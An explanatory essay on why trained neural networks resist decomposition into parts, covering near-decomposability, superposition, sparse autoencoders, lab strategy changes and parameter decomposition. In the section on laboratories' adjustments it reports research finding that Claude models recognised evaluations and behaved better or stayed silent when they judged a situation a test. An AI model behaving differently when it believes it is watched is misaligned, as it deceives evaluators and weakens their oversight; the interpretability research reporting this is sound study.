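# Overparameterisation, continuous weights and nonlinear neurons as obstacles to decomposing neural networks

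## What a neural network is made of and what it means to take one apart

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple unit, the neuron. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, and produces other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph contains a dog or that a particular word comes next. How it computes these outputs depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. A training procedure sets the parameters by making repeated small adjustments until the outputs on a large body of examples are good enough.

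*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who build a network this way decide how it learns but not what it learns. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a trained network has learned by studying its internal workings as well as its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, with the same three steps that would apply to an engine or a piece of software: breaking it into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The second and third steps depend on finding such parts in the first, and it is far from obvious that a trained network has any.

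### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The weights and the bias are parameters. The most common simple choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron in a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024) has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, and a ReLU leaves it unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the activation would be zero.

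The nonlinear function f makes it worthwhile to stack neurons. Without it, a network of any depth could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs. In a standard, fully connected layer, each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so a layer with m neurons and n inputs has m × n weights. These weights form a matrix W, and the whole layer computes f(Wx + b).

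Training starts from random parameters and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full list of parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Weights are continuous numbers because this method needs parameters that can change by tiny amounts. The basic loss depends only on the outputs, so a tidy internal arrangement lowers it only if it improves the outputs.

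### A network small enough to read

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold neuron cannot compute it, since no straight line separates the cases that should give 1 from those that should give 0. Two ReLU neurons and an output are enough. The following version is one that Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook, without the last ReLU on the output, which changes nothing here:

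h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters, including two biases that are zero, and a person can say what each neuron does. h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two when both inputs are on.

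Researchers test such a reading by ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing its value, to see what changes in the output. Holding h2 at zero changes the four outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, of which only the last is wrong, as the reading predicts. Holding h1 at zero instead changes them to 0, 0, 0 and −2.

On three of the four inputs, ablating h2 changes nothing, because h2 was already inactive. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from the more general assumption that a typical network does not use all its machinery on every input, or at least not all of it equally. If it did, they argue, it would have no distinct parts doing different things and could not be divided into separate functional units.

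Even this small network can't be divided in one natural way, into a part that handles x1 and a part that handles x2. Switching x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x2 is 1. Dividing the network into a counter and a both-on detector does work, but a reader has to discover that division.

### What makes a system decomposable

Decomposing a network means dividing it into parts that a person can understand one at a time and then put back together. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the procedure from the life sciences and distinguish three activities. Decomposition proper breaks what a system does into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a piece of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from the pieces. They argue that complex AI systems call for the methods of biology more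 than those of engineering, because the organisation that matters came from training rather than a designer's plan. Biologists studying an animal likewise have no blueprint to consult.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of which systems allow this treatment. He called a system nearly decomposable when its subsystems interact weakly, but not negligibly, compared with the interactions inside each of them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. It is divided into rooms with well-insulated walls, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours each room has settled at its own temperature, almost regardless of the others. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

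A table of coefficients describes how heat flows in the building. Each coefficient is the rate at which heat passes between a pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and no coefficient outside the blocks is bigger than some small number ε.

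In any system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through aggregates in the long run. Once each room has settled to an even temperature, for example, an observer can learn as much from one thermometer per room as from one per cubicle. A scientist can therefore study one part alone, using only a summary of what is inside the others.

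How many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be. Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but Simon thought them common in nature, and thought systems in which almost everything affects almost everything else about equally "far rarer and less typical". He explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he has to put it down. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. By this argument, the complex things that evolution has had time to produce are mainly those built from stable pieces.

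That argument does not carry over to trained networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together at every step and, unlike the watchmakers, never has to set aside unfinished work. Some other pressure may still push a network towards modules, meaning groups of units that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest, but the watchmaker parable is not a reason to expect it. Simon also wrote that complex systems without this layered structure might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because following their behaviour would mean tracking more interactions than anyone can remember or compute.

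His heat example is also an easy case because it is linear. The flow between two cubicles is proportional to their difference in temperature, and the separate flows add. The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that nonlinear causation is a problem for near-decomposability, and that the 1962 paper does not address it. A small coefficient guarantees a small influence only if influences add. The XOR network is a minimal example in which they don't, since the effect of one input changes sign with the value of the other.

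### Why programs and digital circuits come apart

Engineers design digital circuits and software to be nearly decomposable. An AND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, so a four-row table fully describes its logic. A voltage slightly off its proper level still counts as a 1, so the next gate corrects small errors instead of passing them on. Larger units interact through narrow interfaces. For example, a sorting routine takes a list and returns a list, so a programmer can replace it with a faster one without rereading the rest of the program.

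A designer could use such gates to build XOR as "x1 or x2, but not both", and anyone who knows the gates could read the function off the diagram. The two-neuron network is nearly as easy to read, but it doesn't correct small errors in its signals. If the bias of h2 moves from −1 to −1.1, the output for the input pair 1, 1 becomes 0.2 instead of 0. A digital gate would round the 0.2 to 0, but in a larger network the next layer would compute with it.

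GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates the step up in scale, though it is tiny compared with current models. It is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in a text and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text through several attention heads working in parallel, and a block of neurons, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

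GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Its lists are 768 numbers long, and each layer's block contains 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes 768 inputs and feeds 768 outputs, so a single block has about 4.7 million weights. A complete table for an AND gate needs four lines, while one for a single GPT-2 neuron would need 2⁷⁶⁸ lines, a number with 232 digits, even if its inputs could only be 0 or 1. In fact, the inputs can be any number.

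Four properties set a network like this apart from a program or a digital circuit:

- It is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to compute the function it has learned. The surplus may bury the working parts, or it may leave several different divisions into parts equally good.
- Its weights are continuous numbers, so there may be no clear line between a connection that matters and one that does not.
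- Its neurons are nonlinear functions of hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the effect of any one input may depend on all the others.
- It is flat, meaning that its layers have all-to-all connections with no designed grouping of neurons into modules, so the wiring diagram gives no hint of where one part stops and the next begins.

Simon used "flat" differently, to describe a system with a very large number of subsystems on one level, such as a diamond. A transformer's designers divided it into layers, attention heads and blocks, so it is flat only inside each block.

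### Looking for parts in a real network

According to Sharkey and colleagues, none of the components that the architecture supplies has worked well as a unit for taking a network apart. Single neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, which means that each responds to several unrelated things. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some of what a language model represents may be spread over several of them. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for polysemanticity, in which a neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on both. A neuron that passes this test can't be fully described by a single concept. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

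Researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that each carry out one behaviour. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads that together let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Many circuit studies judge success by whether the subset alone reproduces the model's performance on a set of test inputs for that behaviour. Finding a circuit achieves less than decomposing the network, because it describes one behaviour and leaves the rest of the network unexamined.

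Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tried to account for every neuron in the last block of GPT-2 Small. Balogh could name the roles of 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons. Five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", ten suppress wrong candidates, five detect boundaries such as the start of a new paragraph, and seven each respond to a different linguistic property. The other neurons, about 3,040, had no roles that could be identified one neuron at a time. None of the eleven earlier blocks showed a comparable structure.

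Balogh then ablated the named groups and measured perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Removing the five common-word neurons raised it by only 0.2%, although they supply 54% of the size of this machinery's output on the words where it is most active. So the size of a part's output is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the ten suppressors raised perplexity by 1.3%, and removing the five boundary detectors lowered it by 0.3%. Those three changes sum to 1.2%, but removing all twenty neurons at once raised perplexity by 2.1%. The groups evidently compensate for one another to some extent, so studying each alone understates their combined effect. In a nearly decomposable system, such interactions should be small.

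Researchers draw different conclusions from difficulties like these. Some think trained networks cannot be described briefly in terms of parts. Others think the parts exist but are not individual neurons or weights. Still others think networks can be decomposed only if people train them to be decomposable.

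## The view that trained networks have no short description in parts

The most pessimistic view is that a trained network is complicated because the world is complicated, and that no choice of parts will make its description short. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued for this view by comparing what people can say about a network before and after training.

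Researchers can describe a network almost completely before it is trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines after taking a course on the subject. Training then sets the values of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and compute every activation, so in one sense they still have a complete description, but "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a description would amount to understanding if an engineer could use it to write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training one.

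### Why the weights might not compress

Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games, and attempts to distil good play into books have largely failed. They call the rules of good Go play heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small set of rules, the ones left out still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Even if only 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games are reasonably likely, a rule that halves the number worth considering hardly helps, because it would take about 5,300 such halvings to get down to one.

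However, a large number of possible games doesn't by itself show that a game has no short strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps grow, but a player can play perfectly with one rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of 1s in every column. Go could also have a short strategy that nobody has found, and the evidence against one is that people have searched for a long time without success.

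Engineers can shrink a network by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Lillicrap and Kording report that such techniques could not readily bring networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. AlexNet, the network that made ImageNet famous in 2012, has about 60 million, so the view is compatible with a very large surplus. Its holders argue that the remaining 100,000 are still unreadable. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits, a much easier task, proved hard to translate into a form that people could read. But the 100,000 figure reflects what engineers had managed by 2019, with one possible exception that Lillicrap and Kording mention, rather than a proven minimum.

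They expected even the shortest description of a trained network to be long, because most of the information in the network comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. These facts can't be derived from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to hold more than a megabyte of information about their own language, and a system that performs like a person presumably needs a similar amount of information.

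This argument is not enough to support the view, because something can be hard to compress and still easy to decompose. A telephone directory is hard to compress because no rule predicts the numbers, but each entry makes sense alone and can be changed without affecting the others. A network's knowledge of balloons might be similar. To show that a network also resists decomposition, a pessimist has to add either that it has no distinct pieces or that its pieces depend heavily on one another.

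### Fitting without rules

An overparameterised network might not need distinct parts. With enough parameters and examples, it can interpolate, predicting each new case from similar training examples without having to find the rule behind the data.

A fully connected network with one input, three hidden layers of 300 neurons each and one output has about 180,600 weights. After training on 10,000 slightly noisy points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5, it predicts new points in that range as well as the sine formula does. Its predictions fail outside that range, whereas the formula, which has only one free parameter, works for every x.

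A researcher who looked for a sine function inside this network might find something resembling one, but only because the data had that shape. Similarly, natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings without design, and a biologist who reads elegant principles into the result may be describing the surroundings. Where training data cover a domain densely, interpolation can work so well that a network gains nothing from a more general rule, so it may not contain one.

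The sine network shows that a network can perform well without a compact rule. It doesn't settle whether large networks ever contain such rules. A network that interpolates may still have parts, since a set of local patches, each covering a short stretch of the curve, would be a kind of decomposition, though a long one.

### Many weak connections

A more practical argument is that researchers' explanations leave out weak connections that contribute to a network's performance. Reverse engineering has worked well on some pieces of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Researchers can explain, for example, how some of its neurons detect curves. They might hope to extend such explanations to fur textures and nose shapes, and eventually to how the network tells dogs from cats. But units in a trained network have many weak connections besides a few strong ones. The strong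 connections carry the obvious part of a computation, and progressively weaker ones refine it further.

Whether this matters depends on how the weak contributions combine. Suppose a neuron with 768 inputs, like those in GPT-2 Small, receives a contribution of 1 from each of ten inputs and 0.02 from each of the other 758. The strong contributions add up to 10 and the weak ones to about 15. If the weak contributions had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.55 in either direction, and a researcher could ignore them. Training might produce either arrangement, so only experiments on real networks can show which one occurs.

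If the weak connections do matter, researchers should expect less from reverse engineering. They could label some features and draw a plausible circuit between them, but an attempt to swap the network's perception of dogs and cats would be brittle, because information would still pass through connections that the circuit omits. An audit based on such circuits could catch the largest and most obvious problems but could not rule out others. Developers would need good arguments for a system's safety before training it, and could use interpretability to check details of those arguments.

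Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reach a harsher conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They class networks with weather and brains as complex systems, which have "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Weak links made Simon's building easy to divide, but in these systems they are an obstacle because there are so many of them and their effects do not simply add. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a thought neuron by neuron.

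Hendrycks and Hiscott's most concrete argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Explaining the model that briefly would mean compressing it by a factor of a billion. They suggest that if this were possible, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. A short explanation can leave things out, but it tends to lose the unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

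Requiring a description of a network to fit in a paragraph is a strict standard. Programmers work on operating systems without keeping the whole system in mind, by reading one part at a time and knowing where to look for the others. The argument from size therefore counts against a short summary of a whole model, but much less against a long description with a good index. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because it applies to any description that captures most of a model's behaviour and misses the rest.

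Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record, writing that "the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to different kinds in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, but the components they identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

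They instead favour representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. This also involves finding something meaningful inside a network, so they object more to parts on the scale of neurons and circuits than to parts in general.

The writer David Chapman's criticism is broader still, and covers the technology as a whole. The notes to *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), an audio version of one of his chapters, describe neural networks as expensive, deceptive, data-hungry, "poorly understood, unfixably unreliable" and inherently limited. People generally agree that networks are poorly understood today, but it doesn't follow that they always will be.

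### How the laboratories have adjusted

Two leading AI companies have moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they are disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including their own, and list several obstacles. Superposition can spread features over more than one layer. Models now work through long chains of generated text and calls to other software, which makes the overall algorithm much more complicated. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret.

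The error of sparse autoencoders is a further obstacle. These auxiliary networks approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the error will go away. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that substituting these approximations at a single layer usually made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

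Nanda and colleagues now prefer problems with a measurable result, and their leading example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the rest of the model's workings.

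Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also stresses urgency, because models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

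One of the newer tools translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The tool helped uncover cases where Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. It does not divide the network into parts. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may make things up.

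Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew opposite lessons from DeepMind's decision. One called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another warned that choosing research by its expected usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, whose uses are almost impossible to predict.

### No short description, or none worth the cost

Neither laboratory has concluded that networks have no parts. Nanda and colleagues write that they "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment". They say that such work should continue, but that an additional researcher will probably achieve more by working on something else.

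The claim that a trained network has no short description differs from the claim that finding one takes a lot of effort. Let D(ε) be the length of the shortest description that predicts the network's behaviour with an error of at most ε. The first claim means that D(ε) stays very large unless ε is too large for the description to be useful. Its truth does not depend on how much effort anyone puts into the search. The second claim can be true even where D(ε) is small, and it can stop being true, for example if AI agents make the search easy.

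The two claims also need different evidence. One good short description of a network would refute the claim that none exists, whereas a failed search can only make that claim more plausible. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest exact description of every object, so there is no general way to settle the question by calculation. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that if this is impossible, researchers should look for ways to prove it. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closer to making both claims, since they doubt that a graspable explanation exists and advise planners to assume that the search will fail.

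### Whether the methods were at fault

The obvious reply to this view is that researchers have failed so far because their methods were poor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives grounds for taking this reply seriously. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list may therefore reflect the methods rather than the networks, but past successes are open to the same doubt.

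Newer results suggest that the choice of method matters greatly. In 2023, a study at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports very different figures for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Preliminary audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

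Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, from the same family of image networks that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata now claims to understand most of this network, and found versions of it interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

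Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

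These findings are strong evidence that some of what is inside a network is readable, but weaker evidence that the network has a short description. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so a list of what each one does would be very long, and it would still omit the far more numerous connections between them. Lillicrap and Kording's test requires a description from which an engineer could build a working model, and the list alone would not be enough.

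*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their groups of neurons on each word. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a description could leave out most of the weak activity, but Bushnaq warns that such percentages can mislead. When a model's loss is already low, reducing it slightly further takes a great deal of training, so a small increase can mean a large drop in ability.

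### What the view predicts

Lillicrap and Kording name three features that might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks: strong modularity, approximate linearity and high noise. High noise would limit how much the exact strength of a connection can matter. If trained networks lack all three features and have no short description, experiments on the four properties should turn out as follows.

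- Overparameterisation: removing the surplus parameters should leave a core that is still far too large to read, and several different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. A small, readable core that handled unusual cases as well as common ones would count against the view.
- Continuous weights: performance should decline steadily as researchers round the weights or delete the smallest, with no natural boundary between weights that matter and weights that don't. It would count against the view if networks worked just as well with a few coarse values, or with most of their weights gone.
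- Nonlinear neurons: the effect of one input should depend on so many others that an accurate summary of a neuron is nearly as long as its list of weights. Proofs that such summaries are hard to compute would fit this prediction, while short rules that correctly predicted typical neurons on new data would contradict it.
- Flatness: however researchers group the neurons, strong interactions between groups should remain, and the effects of removing groups one at a time should not add up to the effect of removing them together. Balogh's ablations in GPT-2 Small fit this pattern. Modules that formed without any special training, and that researchers could remove or replace without disturbing the rest, would be evidence against it.

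## The view that the parts exist but are not the neurons or single weights

Some researchers take the same difficulties as a sign that people have been dividing networks into the wrong parts. They think a trained network does have parts that can be studied one at a time, but that one part may span many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer, and that a single neuron or weight may belong to several parts. The case for this view starts from superposition. The most direct test of the view is parameter decomposition, in which researchers write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces and try to ensure that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

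### Three features in two neurons

Take a layer of two neurons that has to pass on three features: whether a photograph contains a dog, a car or a tree. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. If each neuron handled one feature, the layer would have to leave one out. Instead, it can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

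dog = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a photograph as the sum of the directions of the features in it. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| In the photograph | Stored pair | Readings for dog, car, tree | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
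| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, caused by the overlap between the directions. The ReLU removes it when only one feature is present. With two features present, both are read at half strength, and with all three, every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. If each object appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the photographs that contain any of them contain more than one.

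The first neuron is positive for dogs and negative for both cars and trees, while the second is positive for cars and negative for trees. A researcher who examined them one at a time would find two polysemantic neurons and miss three features that each have a single meaning.

Larger layers have much more room for features. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small typically overlap by about 0.04 instead of 0.5, so the stream could hold far more than 768 features with little interference. The claim that real language models do this is an inference. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls superposition the likely reason many neurons in these models are hard to explain.

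### Looking for features in the activations

If features are overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover the directions from recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list f, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x ≈ W₂f + b₂

Training pushes most entries of f to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few learned directions, the columns of W₂. In the example above, f in an ideal autoencoder would have three entries, and the activation (1, 0) would give f = (1, 0, 0). A transcoder has a similar design but predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. It replaces the block's computation with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

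Critics object that these methods describe the results of a computation and not the weights that produce them. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the methods are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may differ from the features the model uses in its computations.

Suppose a layer represents ten colours and ten shapes, each with its own direction, and later weights read the colour and the shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with 20 entries describes a red square with two active entries. One with 100 entries can use a single entry for "red square", which is sparser and rebuilds the activations just as well. When a larger dictionary replaces broad features with narrower ones like this, researchers call it feature splitting. Only the later weights show that the network treats colour and shape separately,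 and the autoencoder's training does not involve them. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a defender of the argument agreed that it is "not a knockdown argument", and pointed out that the title doesn't say such work is doomed.

Two training runs of the same autoencoder can also find different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this to a few enormous activations, which in some models put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. In the affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. One autoencoder could account for 99.96% of the variation while missing a third of everything outside that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features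 recurred. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from a correctable flaw, so it is poor evidence that networks lack stable features.

A corrected autoencoder still describes only activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that even an accurate account of when a feature appears does not specify how suppressing it changes the computation. Transcoders come closer to describing the computation, but they have their own weights and wider layers, so they can learn steps that the original network could not carry out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions.

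### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues present a version called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying an input x by this matrix gives u times a single number, v·x. A subcomponent's output is therefore the direction u, scaled by how much of the direction v is in its input.

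The layer with three features and two neurons shows why the choice of pieces matters. Its weight matrix has one row per neuron and one column per feature:

| | dog | car | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Splitting the matrix by rows gives two rank-one pieces, one per neuron. The network needs only the first piece to process a photograph of a dog, but it needs both for a car or a tree. Splitting the matrix by columns gives three rank-one pieces, one per feature, and the network needs only one of them for a photograph of any single object. The second split has more pieces than there are neurons, so VPD allows a matrix to have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

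Countless other sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. VPD trains its subcomponents to meet four requirements that narrow the choice:

- Faithful to the parameters: the pieces add up to the network's weights. Whatever the subcomponents leave over goes into one extra piece per matrix, Δ, which training keeps small and which no input should need.
- Minimal: each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
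- Mechanistically faithful: any selection that includes the needed pieces gives the same output as the whole network, whichever other pieces it also includes.
- Simple: each piece contains as little machinery as possible. Without this requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece.

To apply these requirements, VPD has to estimate which subcomponents are needed for an input. Testing each one directly would take far too long, so VPD trains a second network, the causal-importance function, to predict this. The function takes in the original network's activations and gives each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 for each token (a word or word fragment). A subcomponent with a g of 1 has to stay, while removing one with a g of 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

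Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the original network on some text and record its output.
2. Use the causal-importance function to give every subcomponent its g.
3. Choose a multiplier m between g and 1 for every subcomponent, and between 0 and 1 for Δ, and rebuild each weight matrix from the scaled pieces.
4. Run the network with the rebuilt weights and measure how far its output is from the original.
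5. Adjust the subcomponents and the causal-importance function to reduce this difference, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

The penalty lowers each subcomponent's g, but a subcomponent with a low g may be scaled down to nothing. If the network needs that subcomponent, scaling it down changes the output, and training raises its g again to reduce the difference.

A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms write to the same direction u, one when the input contains v₁ and the other when it contains v₂. Their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is still rank-one, so a single subcomponent could contain both. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is needed, so splitting such a piece in two lowers the total penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some subcomponents performed two unrelated functions.

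### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

A weaker rule would be to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show that this is too weak by describing a deliberately useless decomposition that satisfies it. For each text in the training data, the decomposition has a piece that makes the network produce the right output, and that piece is marked as the only one the text needs. A final piece, which no text needs, makes the pieces add up exactly to the real weights. Removing the unneeded pieces leaves every output unchanged. But the decomposition is only a lookup table, which anyone could build without examining the network.

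A decomposition with a separate piece for each text fails when the unneeded pieces can be present in any combination, because the piece for one text interferes with the output if it is on while the network processes another. This stricter rule also affects pieces that cancel. If one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so VPD has to count both as needed.

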